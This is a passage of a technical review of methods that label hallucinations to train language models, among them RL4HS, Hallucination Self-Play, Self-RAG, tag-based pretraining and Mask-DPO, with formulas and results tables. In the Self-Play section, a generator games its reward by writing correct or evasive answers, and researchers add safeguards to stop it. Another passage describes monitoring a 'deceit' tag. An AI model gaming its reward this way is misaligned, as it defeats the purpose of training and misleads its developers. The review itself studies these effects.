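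The other experiment handed the labels back in a prompt. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to correct each failed solution.

| Hint to the generator | Corrected at first attempt (%) | Corrected within three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Your answer is wrong" | 8.5 | 16.9 |
| Suspect paragraphs marked | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Suspect tokens marked by TokenHD | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| True errors marked | 14.4 | 20.3 |

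TokenHD's hints helped GPT-4o-mini almost as much as perfect hints did, but even with perfect hints it left four out of five solutions uncorrected. Its main problem was that it couldn't do the mathematics, even when it knew where it had gone wrong.

### Why a reward for the right spans favours "no error"

TokenHD scores a text without written reasoning. A discriminator can instead reason in writing before it lists the wrong spans. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether this helps an untrained model. On RAGTruth, Qwen2.5-7B did no better with reasoning than without it on a single attempt, but reasoning gave much better results when the best of up to a hundred attempts was kept. The model could find the right spans but rarely did so on the first try, which suggested that reinforcement learning might help.

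Their method, RL4HS, uses GRPO, with the discriminator now in the role of the policy. Let $S$ be the set of characters inside the human-marked spans and $\hat S$ the set inside the discriminator's spans. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ and } \hat S \text{ are both empty} \\ F_1(\hat S, S) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This measure, also used to test the discriminator, is less fair than it looks because "no error" is easy to get exactly right, while a list of spans nearly always misses a few characters or includes too many.

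Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts on a text without errors, and four list nothing while four flag something. The rewards are 1 and 0, so the advantages are +1 for listing nothing and −1 for flagging. On a text with errors, suppose four attempts again list nothing and get 0, while the other four list spans that earn 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The mean is 0.175 and the standard deviation about 0.27, so listing nothing gets an advantage of −0.64, and the attempts that flag something average +0.64. Over the two texts, training encourages listing nothing more strongly than it discourages it. The discriminator learns to flag less, and Su and colleagues saw its recall decline during training while its precision stayed high.

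Lowering the reward for a correct "no error" doesn't help. If the reward is 0.5 instead of 1, the standard deviation also halves, so dividing by it still gives advantages of +1 and −1. Su and colleagues therefore multiply the advantages by 0.5 after the division, for every text without errors. In the example, this reduces the push towards "no error" on the clean text to 0.5, which is now slightly weaker than the push away from it on the faulty text.

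On RAGTruth, ordinary GRPO gave the 7B model an average precision of 64.9%, recall of 47.3% and F1 of 54.2%. With the correction, precision fell to 62.9%, but recall rose to 51.2% and F1 to 55.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same human labels reached an F1 of 50.1%, so most of the gain over it comes from reinforcement learning with reasoning, and the rest from the correction. The correction didn't help on summaries.

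The trained model's reasoning is less impressive than its scores. In one example, an article says that a restaurant offers catering, which the restaurant's record doesn't mention. The untrained model wrongly stated that the record included catering. The trained model flagged the right words, but its written argument was rambling and repetitive, and suggested that the phrase might be a typing error. Su and colleagues describe such reasoning as faithful and grounded, but this example suggests that the flagged spans are more reliable than the explanations.

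### A generator that learns to err

RL4HS still depends on human-marked spans. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to produce an unlimited supply of faulty answers that stay difficult as the discriminator improves. The method starts with two copies of the same small language model. One becomes the discriminator, and the other becomes a generator that is prompted to produce a plausible but incorrect answer to a question and rewarded in training for errors that are hard to catch. The generator is meant only to help train the discriminator.

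The discriminator first learns the basics from RAGTruth. The two models then take turns. While the discriminator is frozen, the generator reads a question and some passages from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents, and writes a faulty answer. The discriminator checks that answer ten times, with some randomness in its output. If $\hat p$ is the share of checks in which it catches the error, the generator's reward is

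$$r_G = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is trivial} \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat p = 0 \\ g\,(1-\hat p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the answer passes at least one of two tests for being wrong, and 0 if it passes neither. An error that the discriminator catches twice in ten checks earns 0.8, and one that it always catches earns nothing. An error that it never catches also earns nothing, because the discriminator has little to learn from a case it can't solve at all.

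The term $g$ and the penalty of −1 are there because the generator found two shortcuts. The simplest way to write an answer in which the discriminator finds no error is to write a correct one. A faithful answer that the discriminator flags by accident in one check out of ten would earn 0.9, and would then enter the training data with the label "hallucinated". Yang and colleagues block this with two gates, either of which is enough to earn the reward:

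- **The correct answer is missing.** HotpotQA supplies the right answer to each question. A program searches for it in the generator's text, and a language model checks for other names for the same thing.
- **The answer names something new.** A program lists the names, dates and similar items in the text, and looks for any that appear in neither the question nor the passages.

The generator then learned to pass the first gate by not answering the question. In an example from one of the researchers' prompts, the question is what year the English chemist who discovered thallium died. A reply that the chemist was William Crookes, a prominent figure of the mid-nineteenth century, passes the gate because it doesn't contain the correct year, but it has no error for the discriminator to find. A reply that he died in 1905 contains a real error. Keyword rules therefore detect refusals, a language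 model detects evasive replies, and the generator loses a point for either.

Yang and colleagues tested these safeguards by removing them and reading ten answers from each version. With all the safeguards in place, nine of the ten were real hallucinations. The count fell to seven without the penalty for trivial answers and to zero without the gates, although the generator's average reward had risen to 1.0. Ten answers are a small sample, but a drop from nine to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The average of 1.0 is puzzling, since the formula allows at most 0.9 with ten checks. Presumably they calculated it without the rule that gives 0 to errors that every check misses.

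After the generator trains, the discriminator trains on the generator's answers, which all count as wrong, and on an equal number of answers that the original model wrote under instructions to stick to the passages. Yang and colleagues compare this second group with the known answers to remove bad ones. The discriminator lists the spans it considers wrong, and an empty list means it judges the whole answer correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward ignores which spans are listed because the researchers found that such small models can't reliably mark the errors they insert themselves. The discriminator therefore learns which words to mark only from the human labels in RAGTruth.

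The tests likewise concern whole answers. On RAGTruth, a Qwen2.5-7B discriminator that reasons in writing improved from round to round:

| Stage | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on its own filtered reasoning | 79.6 | 59.1 | 67.4 |
| After reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's labels | 79.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 77.1 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 77.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
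| Self-play, round 3 | 77.2 | 72.4 | 74.3 |

The final F1 is about the same as that of GPT-4o with reasoning, 74.5%. Nearly all of the improvement is in recall, which practice on well-hidden errors should improve. But a version without reasoning, fine-tuned directly on RAGTruth's spans, scored 78.9% before any self-play and 80.5% after one round. So where good human labels exist, self-play improves the results slightly but doesn't replace the labels.

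LLM-AggreFact is a broader benchmark that combines eleven datasets. On it, a discriminator based on the smaller Qwen3-4B started with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers) of 82.5%, which rose to 83.8% after one round and 84.4% after two. FaithLens, a specialised discriminator that learned from a much larger model's explanations, scores 86.4%.

The most useful experiment on this benchmark replaced the evolving generator with a frozen one and kept the amount of training the same. After one round, the discriminator scored 83.3%, almost as high as with the evolving generator. After the second, it fell to 73.6%, well below its starting point. Further training on the same kind of error evidently made the discriminator worse, so the gains in later rounds depend on the generator improving. Yang and colleagues report this for a single model, and the size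 of the drop may be partly due to that particular run.

### Which way automatic labellers err

Most of these systems use a language model to label text at some stage, and these models make errors, often by flagging too much. When Su and colleagues compared several models' labels with RAGTruth's human spans, GPT-5 marked 71% of the unsupported text, but only 30% of what it marked was unsupported. The figures for o3 were 63% and 43%. QwQ-32B marked too little, finding just 9% of the unsupported text, and 53% of what it marked was unsupported.

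Whole-answer verdicts have the same bias. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o caught 91% of the faulty answers in RAGTruth, but only 54% of the answers it flagged were faulty. When it reasoned in writing first, precision rose to 68% and recall fell to 83%.

A model can also judge correctly that an answer is faulty but mark the wrong words. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B flagged 90% of the faulty answers. In Su and colleagues' tests, it marked only 32% of the unsupported text, which is the figure that matters for training on token labels. The two teams may have prompted the model differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that it often detects a problem but marks the wrong part of the answer.

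In mathematics, the critics seem more prone to missing errors than to flagging correct tokens. Min and colleagues don't report this directly, but it follows from their AUC scores. For a labeller that gives only yes-or-no labels, the AUC is the average of its recall and the share of correct tokens it leaves unflagged. GPT-4.1's AUC on Math-500 is 0.70, so unless it wrongly flagged more than a tenth of the correct tokens, it found at most about half of the wrong ones. A labeller comparing each phrase with a document can easily mistake small differences for errors, whereas a model that can't solve a mathematical problem may miss a slip in the solution.

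These biases can also enter test datasets. In October 2026, Bar-Shalom and colleagues needed labels to test a monitor that reads a model's attention patterns. They had Qwen2.5-32B label the answers of three models that RAGTruth doesn't cover, and audited the labels by hand. Such labels call for caution, because Su and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, prompted without reasoning, had a precision of 34% and a recall of 44% against spans marked by humans. A monitor tested on such labels scores higher when it agrees with the labeller, even where the labeller is wrong.

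The labeller's method also matters. It can split an answer into claims and check each one, or judge the answer as a whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, March 2026) compared the two approaches using the same models and similarly detailed instructions. The judges labelled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference.

On questions where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking claim by claim was at least as accurate as judging the whole answer for all four models, and clearly better for two of them. Gemini Flash Lite, for example, was 96% accurate claim by claim and 93% accurate on whole answers. Judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose references cover several possible meanings. The flawed answers there were true but left out half of the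 reference. GPT-4.1, checking claim by claim, recognised only 16% of them as incomplete, because every claim it checked was true and the procedure didn't include a search for missing ones. The most accurate method on ASQA, at 87% to 98%, was to split the reference into claims and look for each of them in the answer.

The better method therefore depends on whether an omission counts as an error. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers himself and accepted several that were correct but incomplete. By those labels, checking the answer's claims did better by one or two answers for each of the three models he compared. Token labels have to follow this looser standard, because an omission has no token to label.

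## Self-RAG: labels written into the training text

TokenHD and Hallucination Self-Play each produce a discriminator separate from the generator it checks. Developers can instead add each label to the generator's vocabulary as a special token and write it into the training text. The generator then learns to read and write labels with the same next-token loss it uses for ordinary words. FAVA also puts error tags inside the text, but uses them to train a separate model that edits other models' answers.

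### Good and bad tags

Researchers first used such tags to control style and topic. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used them during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from a large collection of documents. They wanted to keep the model from imitating offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke the standard style guide. Their models were small, with 124 million parameters.

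For offensive language, a classifier scored every sentence in the collection. A program then put a "good" tag in front of each sentence that passed a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. The model trained on all of it. If $x$ is everything that comes before a sentence, $c$ is the tag and $y$ is the sentence, the loss for that sentence is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tag first}} = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

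The second term teaches the model what sentences look like after each tag. To generate text, the researchers supplied the "good" tag and let the model continue. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), in the tests on offensive language and personal information they also set the probability of both tags to zero after that first tag, so the model could not switch to "bad" partway through.

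The tags reduced the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Removing bad documents from the training data also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method Korbak and colleagues tried. Introducing the tags halfway through training was less effective, with a score of 0.0018 on personal information, compared with 0.0013 when the tags were used throughout. The tags didn't make the models safe against deliberate attacks, since an automated attacker was still finding more effective prompts after ten rounds.

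A forum post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposed doing this for a whole training corpus, with tags for deceit, power-seeking, anger and many other things. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimated chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) While the model generates text, a program would record the probability of the "deceit" tag and then set it to zero to forbid the tag. Developers could treat a high recorded value as a warning that the model was about to produce something deceitful. The post acknowledges that somebody has to list the bad behaviours in advance, that skilled attackers can probably fool the classifier, and that each change to the tags means pretraining again. A further problem is that if the classifier misses some deceitful sentences in the corpus, the generator learns to write similar sentences without the tag, and forbidding the tag doesn't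 prevent them.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried something similar on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scattered a warning tag through harmful passages in the pretraining data. During generation, a program looked one token ahead and discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. After further training on harmless maths problems, about 8% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 30% for a model that had seen the tags only in fine-tuning. The tags probably don't explain the whole difference, because the better model appears to have also trained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons, which by themselves reduced the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

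### How Self-RAG makes its labels

Toxicity is usually visible in the sentence itself, but judging whether a sentence is supported requires evidence. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) provides some of this evidence by having a search program find passages related to the question, which the generator reads before answering. In *SELF-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to decide when to search and to label both the passages it receives and the sentences it writes.

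Self-RAG first used GPT-4 to judge between about 4,000 and 19,000 examples for each of four kinds of label, and checked 20 of GPT-4's judgements of each kind by hand. It then trained a critic, a 7-billion-parameter copy of Llama 2, to reproduce GPT-4's judgements.

| Label | Possible values | Position in the text | GPT-4 agrees with the researchers (%) | Critic agrees with GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
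| Retrieve | yes, no, keep using the last passage | before a sentence | 95 | 93.8 |
| Relevant | relevant, irrelevant | between the passage and the sentence | 95 | 80.2 |
| Supported | fully, partially, not supported | after the sentence | 90 | 93.5 |
| Useful | 1 to 5 | at the end of the answer | 80 | 73.5 |

The critic's agreement is above 90% for only two of the four kinds of label, though Asai and colleagues describe it as above 90% for most. The low agreement on usefulness matters least, because most of the confusion is between scores of 4 and 5.

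The critic next labelled about 150,000 questions and instructions with existing answers written by people or other language models. For each sentence in an answer that seemed to need evidence, it judged a set of retrieved passages. A program then inserted the highest-ranked passage that was relevant and at least partially supported the sentence. If none qualified, the program inserted a random one with its unfavourable labels and still kept the sentence in the training text.

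Suppose one of these answers is the earlier sentence about Ada Lovelace, with 1816 in place of 1815. The training text would contain a "retrieve" label, the source passage, the label "relevant", the sentence, the label "partially supported" and a usefulness score. The support label covers the whole sentence, so it doesn't identify the year as the error.

The generator, a Llama 2 model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trains on this text with the next-token loss, skipping the retrieved passages. If $x$ now includes the passage and its relevance label, and $r$ is the support label, the loss for one sentence is

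$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label last}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, y)$$

After training, the generator writes its own labels and no longer needs the critic.

### Choosing between sentences by their labels

When Self-RAG answers a question, it first computes the probability of "retrieve: yes" relative to "retrieve: no". In most of the experiments, a value above 0.2 triggered a search. The generator then writes one candidate sentence for each of the top five or ten passages and labels every candidate. A program scores a candidate $y$, written from passage $d$, as follows:

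$$f(y,d) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, d) + w_{\text{rel}}\,s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\,s_{\text{use}}$$

The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. The scores $s$ come from the probabilities of the labels, so a doubtful "fully supported" counts for less than a confident one:

- $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability of "relevant" as a share of the two relevance labels.
- $s_{\text{sup}}$ is the probability of "fully supported" plus half that of "partially supported", as a share of the three support labels.
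- $s_{\text{use}}$ is an average over the five usefulness scores, which count from −1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.

The program keeps the two best partial answers, extends each by another sentence and repeats, a procedure called beam search.

Say a user asks who Ada Lovelace was, and the search returns two passages. One contains the facts about her birth and marriage. The other is about the programming language Ada and mentions only that it was named after her. From the second passage the generator has to supply the dates from memory, and it gets the year wrong. With invented but plausible probabilities, the scores would be:

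| | Passage about her life | Passage about the language |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year in the sentence | 1815 | 1816 |
| Probability of the sentence | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Relevance score | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Probability of full, partial and no support | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 |
| Support score | 0.875 | 0.175 |
| Usefulness score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total $f$ | 2.275 | 1.225 |

The correct sentence ranks higher, although the generator assigned the wrong one five times the probability. The probability of a whole sentence is usually small, so the labels largely determine the ranking.

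The ranking doesn't always exclude errors. If the generator had miscopied the year from the good passage, and the sentence had been labelled "partially supported" with certainty, its total would have been 1.9. That is lower than the correct sentence's total but well above the other candidate's, so the user would see the wrong year if no candidate scored higher.

Developers can change the weights without retraining. When Asai and colleagues raised the weight on support, the cited passages backed the answers more often, but the answers became less fluent. Developers can also reject any sentence labelled "no support".

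### Results in 2023

The most useful baseline is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same answers without labels or passages and given retrieved passages only at test time.

| Model | PopQA | PubHealth | Biographies | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 31.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, same answers | 48.7 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 |
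| ChatGPT with retrieval | 50.8 | 54.7 | – | 40.7 | 65.1 |

PopQA contains questions about obscure people and things, PubHealth contains health claims to be judged true or false, and the biographies column shows how many of the claims in a generated biography are supported. Self-RAG does better than the baseline on all three. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions, its answers are no more correct than the baseline's, but its citations are far better. Much of the citation gap probably comes from the format, because Self-RAG writes each sentence from a particular passage and can cite it automatically, whereas the baseline was never trained with passages.

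Asai and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the method, using versions trained on 50,000 examples. A generator trained without the critic's labels did much worse, but it also lost the critic's choice of passages, because it always trained with the top-ranked passage. A more controlled test kept the same training and dropped only the support score from the ranking. Results on ASQA got worse, so the support labels help to choose between sentences, at least on the 150 questions in that test.

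The method also made the generator depend heavily on the retrieved passages. Only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers to two sets of factual questions were missing from those passages, compared with 15% to 20% for other models. This makes its answers easier to check, but a poor search harms them more.

### Self-RAG as a baseline and a component

*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) shows this weakness in a test of Self-RAG on completing facts, such as where a given person studied. The paper's own method, RC-RAG, leaves the generator untrained. It searches with several phrasings of the same relation ("educated at", "alma mater") and has GPT-4o-mini summarise what it finds. On MALT, a dataset of rare facts, RC-RAG with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 58.6% exactly right, and Self-RAG, built on the same size of model, got 54.2%. RECOMP, another method from 2023, got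 37.1%.

On a second dataset, the two systems tied at 60.8% for facts that appear often in the document collection. For rare facts, Self-RAG fell to 43.0% and RC-RAG only to 52.8%. Self-RAG can use its labels to rank the passages that a search returns, but not to recover a passage that the search missed. GPT-4o-mini's summaries may also account for a good part of RC-RAG's lead, because removing the extra phrasings from every stage of RC-RAG lowered its score by less than four points in a test with a different generator.

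*Learning to Retrieve and Reason on Knowledge Graph through Active Self-Reflection* (2025) applies Self-RAG's relevance and usefulness labels to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents Self-RAG as one of the main retrieval designs. It also covers CRAG, which avoids relying on a generator to grade its own work. In CRAG, a separate evaluator grades the retrieved documents and triggers a web search if none is clearly good.

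### Whether the generator judges as well as its critic

Self-RAG discards the critic on the assumption that the generator has learned to judge equally well. This is plausible because the 7B generator starts from the same Llama 2 model as the critic and is trained on many more labelled examples. A model can even outperform the critics that labelled its training data, as TokenHD did with most of its critics, though Self-RAG learns from only one.

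Asai and colleagues don't report how often the generator's labels match the critic's. But they had people check 50 samples of the generator's output, and the relevance and support labels mostly agreed with the human judgements. In one failure, the generator was asked who wrote *The Lie*. It retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, answered "Sam Harris", and labelled the answer fully supported.

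Even a perfect copy of the critic would make the same mistakes. If GPT-4 is right about support 90% of the time, the critic matches GPT-4 93.5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the critic is right about 84% of the time. This figure is rough because the 90% comes from 20 examples.

The generator's task is also harder than the critic's was, because it has to label its own answers rather than those of people and other models. If it misreads a passage while writing a sentence, it may well misread it the same way when judging the sentence. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) found that a model was lenient towards its own output in a system that fills gaps in knowledge graphs. Qwen2.5-7B approved its own additions more readily than the independent judge DeepSeek-V3 did, but showed no such bias towards another system's additions. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a perfect standard, but a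 general tendency by Qwen2.5-7B to approve would have affected both sets of additions.

Beam search makes any leniency worse because it selects the highest-scoring sentence. Suppose five candidates are all unsupported, and the generator wrongly labels one unsupported sentence in ten as fully supported. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one candidate gets the wrong label, and that candidate will probably be selected. The generator may therefore match its critic on text like the training data and still be less reliable on the sentences it selects. Checking the final answer with an independent discriminator would be a sensible precaution.

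### Whether labelled errors still teach the model to err

The other assumption behind these methods is that a model can learn from bad text without learning to write it, if the text is labelled. The two loss formulas above show that this depends on where the label goes.

When a tag precedes each training text, the model still learns to write bad text, but mainly after the "bad" tag. Models prompted with that tag tended to produce toxic sentences. The good behaviour depends on the "good" tag keeping the two kinds of text separate, and attacks on these models showed that it does so imperfectly.

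Self-RAG puts the support label after the sentence, so the term $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the generator learns to imitate unsupported sentences as strongly as supported ones. The label teaches the generator to recognise unsupported sentences, but nothing in the loss makes them less likely. The relevance label comes before the sentence, so it can work like Korbak's tag, and the generator can learn that sentences following "irrelevant" often have nothing to do with the passage. It doesn't help when the passage is relevant but the sentence goes beyond it. Self-RAG then relies on the ranking to remove the error.

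In practice the harm may be small, because "not supported" in Self-RAG's training data means only that the search found no supporting passage, and many of those sentences are presumably true. Training with the same loss on text full of real errors would be more dangerous.

Several experiments favour keeping bad text and labelling it over deleting it:

- Maini and colleagues found that training on only the safest documents raised the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model never learned how to deal with harmful content.
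- Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on harmful documents with short moral comments inserted. These models resisted attacks better than one that skipped the harmful documents in the loss, even though each comment came after the text it discussed.
- *Introspective X Training* (2026) got better results in mathematics from tagging all the data by quality than from keeping only the best.

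These results concern harmful content and general quality, and may not hold for false statements, because a model that has learned a wrong birth year may repeat it in any context, whereas it can know an insult without using it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested this more directly by fine-tuning models on documents that contained false facts. Training on a document could increase the model's belief in the false facts even when a notice warned that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, though the warnings weakened the effect.

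A label therefore protects less against factual errors than the toxicity experiments suggest, and a label placed after the error probably protects even less. Self-RAG could test this with little extra work by training a second generator without the loss on unsupported sentences but with the loss on their labels. That generator would still learn to recognise unsupported sentences, but it wouldn't be trained to write them.

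## Mask-DPO: sentence labels in preference training

Self-RAG uses labels to train a generator to recognise unsupported sentences, but its training loss still rewards the generator for writing them. Preference training can make such sentences less likely, because it uses a worse answer as well as a better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) applied it to factual errors in a method called FactTune. The generator writes several answers to a prompt, such as a request for a biography. FactScore then splits each answer into claims, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and reports the share that are supported. Any two answers with different scores form a pair for DPO, with the higher-scoring one preferred.

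FactTune made biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more accurate. They averaged 13.5 correct claims and 6.5 wrong ones after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 19.3 correct and 2.8 wrong after FactTune. But FactTune judges every claim and then uses only the average for each answer. Since most answers mix true and false statements, the training also rewards false statements in preferred answers and penalizes true ones in rejected answers.

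### What DPO does to each sentence

The DPO loss depends on $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$, which measure how much more likely the preferred and rejected answers have become since training began. For an answer with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$, this measure is a sum:

$$g(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

Here $s_{<i}$ is the sentences before $s_i$. A training step moves the weights in the direction

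$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)])\big)\Big[\sum_{i \in y_w} \nabla_\theta\, g_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in y_l} \nabla_\theta\, g_j\Big]$$

The factor in front is the same for every sentence. The step therefore pushes up the probability of every sentence in the preferred answer, including the false ones, and pushes down the probability of every sentence in the rejected answer, including the true ones.

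### How Mask-DPO removes the wrong sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, keep the pairs but drop the sentences that push the wrong way:

1. The generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions.
2. An annotator model, ANAH-v2, compares every sentence with a reference document. It labels the sentence as correct, contradicted, unverifiable or free of facts. Contradicted and unverifiable sentences count as false, and the others as true.
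3. A program pairs the answer that has the highest share of true sentences with the one that has the lowest. It discards the pair if the preferred answer has no true sentence or the rejected answer has no false one.
4. The generator trains on the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one.

The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{true}(y_w)} g_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{false}(y_l)} g_j\Big]\Big)$$

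The masked sentences remain in the text as context for later ones, but the loss ignores their own probability. Suppose that the reference document for Ada Lovelace also names her father, and that the two answers have two sentences each:

| Answer | Sentence | Label | Effect of DPO | Effect of Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. | true | more likely | more likely |
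| Preferred | She married William King in 1835. | true | more likely | more likely |
| Rejected | Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1816. | false | less likely | less likely |
| Rejected | Her father was the poet Byron. | true | less likely | none |

Before training, every $g_i$ is 0 and both losses are 0.69. Suppose the generator then changes only by making the sentence about Byron less likely, which lowers that sentence's $g_i$ to −2. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss drops to 0.13, as if the generator had improved, while the Mask-DPO loss stays at 0.69.

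The mask also lets training lower the probability of a false sentence that opens both answers. DPO can't do this because the sentence has the same words and context in both answers, so its two terms in the loss cancel. Mask-DPO drops the sentence from the preferred answer but keeps it in the rejected one.

### The annotator

Almost the same team had built the annotator a year earlier, in *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). They started with *ANAH* (2024), a dataset of about 12,000 answer sentences labelled with human help, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it. They used this model to label answers from more models, then answers on more topics. It labelled each sentence several times, and they kept the majority label. After each round they retrained it on the larger dataset, which eventually contained about 822,000 sentences. The final annotator labelled 89.55% of test sentences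 correctly, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4.

About one label in ten is still wrong, and choosing the best of 32 answers probably makes this worse, as ranking by labels does in Self-RAG. If the annotator accepts a false sentence in the preferred answer, that sentence stays in the loss and the model is trained to imitate it.

### Results under two graders

Gu and colleagues tested the trained generator on 177 questions from the ANAH data, about topics it had not trained on, and on 183 requests for biographies. Because ANAH-v2 had supplied the training labels, they also graded the answers with FactScore.

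| Model | ANAH test, ANAH-v2 (% of sentences correct) | ANAH test, FactScore (% of facts correct) | Biographies, FactScore (%) | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.19 | 19.43 | 30.29 | 16.83 | 31.57 |
| With FactTune | 56.83 | 22.67 | 37.97 | 15.93 | 23.97 |
| With DPO on the same pairs, no mask | 68.44 | 23.43 | – | – | – |
| With Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 | 39.39 | 12.16 | 15.24 |
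| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.44 | 21.92 | 40.47 | 23.58 | 31.59 |

As measured by ANAH-v2, Mask-DPO removed more than half of the model's errors, and the trained model did far better than one almost nine times its size. About two thirds of the gain came from DPO on the new pairs and one third from the mask.

FactScore shows a much smaller improvement. The share of facts scored as wrong on the ANAH test fell only from 81% to 74%, and the mask contributed 2 points instead of 9. Because both measures improved, Gu and colleagues conclude that the generator hasn't seriously exploited weaknesses in the annotator. That seems right, but the 77.53% score probably overstates how much more accurate the answers became.

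The biographies also became less informative. They contained half as many wrong facts, but also over a quarter fewer correct ones. The 70B model reached about the same percentage with nearly twice as many correct facts.

Mask-DPO's scoring encourages this, because leaving out a doubtful fact raises the share of true sentences, and a sentence with no facts counts as true. For example, the original model's definition of the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, included the material, greenstone. The trained model left that out and defined it as a carved pendant that typically depicts a child. The mask itself doesn't seem to cause the brevity, since the generator wrote about 940 sentences on the ANAH test before training, 650 after DPO without the mask and 710 after Mask-DPO.

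Training lowered the generator's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.7% to 47.7%, but slightly improved its performance on easier mathematics.

### Which answers and questions to train on

The gains depend heavily on training the generator on its own answers. Llama scored 49.19% on the ANAH test before training, and 59.43% after Gu and colleagues trained it on pairs from another model, InternLM2-7B. They also tried giving Llama the reference document while it wrote the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones. This should have made the preferred answers more accurate, but the trained generator scored 39.43%.

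Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two prompts. After training, the generator wrote more than twice as many sentences as before, and 1,347 of them were wrong, compared with 476 originally. These counts suggest that it had learned to write the detailed answers that the document made possible, and that it got the details wrong without the document.

Adding topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.03%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.04%. With two thirds of the data, the gap narrowed to 1.5 points.

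To explain why training carries over to new topics, Gu and colleagues propose that a model stores topics in a kind of network and makes mistakes by confusing neighbouring topics. Correcting one topic would then help those near it. They split the training topics into two halves, according to how close the model's representations of them were to those of the test topics. Training on the near half gave 73.43%, and training on the far half gave 68.94%. When they measured closeness with other models' representations, the gap was under one point.

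The Mask-DPO paper also argues that training changed the generator's knowledge, because the trained version kept its advantage when ANAH-v2 picked the best of many answers from each version. With 256 attempts, the original generator reached 80.98% and the trained one 94.09%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ANAH-v2 also graded the answers, and vaguer answers are easier to get right. The training can't have taught the generator facts about topics it never covered. A simpler explanation is that the generator learned to leave out details it was unsure of, which would also account for the shorter biographies.

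### One wrong year in a long sentence

The original Lovelace example puts her birth and marriage in one sentence, which ANAH-v2 would label false because of the year 1816. If the sentence is in the rejected answer, Mask-DPO makes the true statement about her marriage less likely. If it is in the preferred answer, the mask skips the whole sentence, so the generator learns nothing from the true part. If there were a full stop after "1816", the marriage would have its own label, and training would not penalise the true statement about it.

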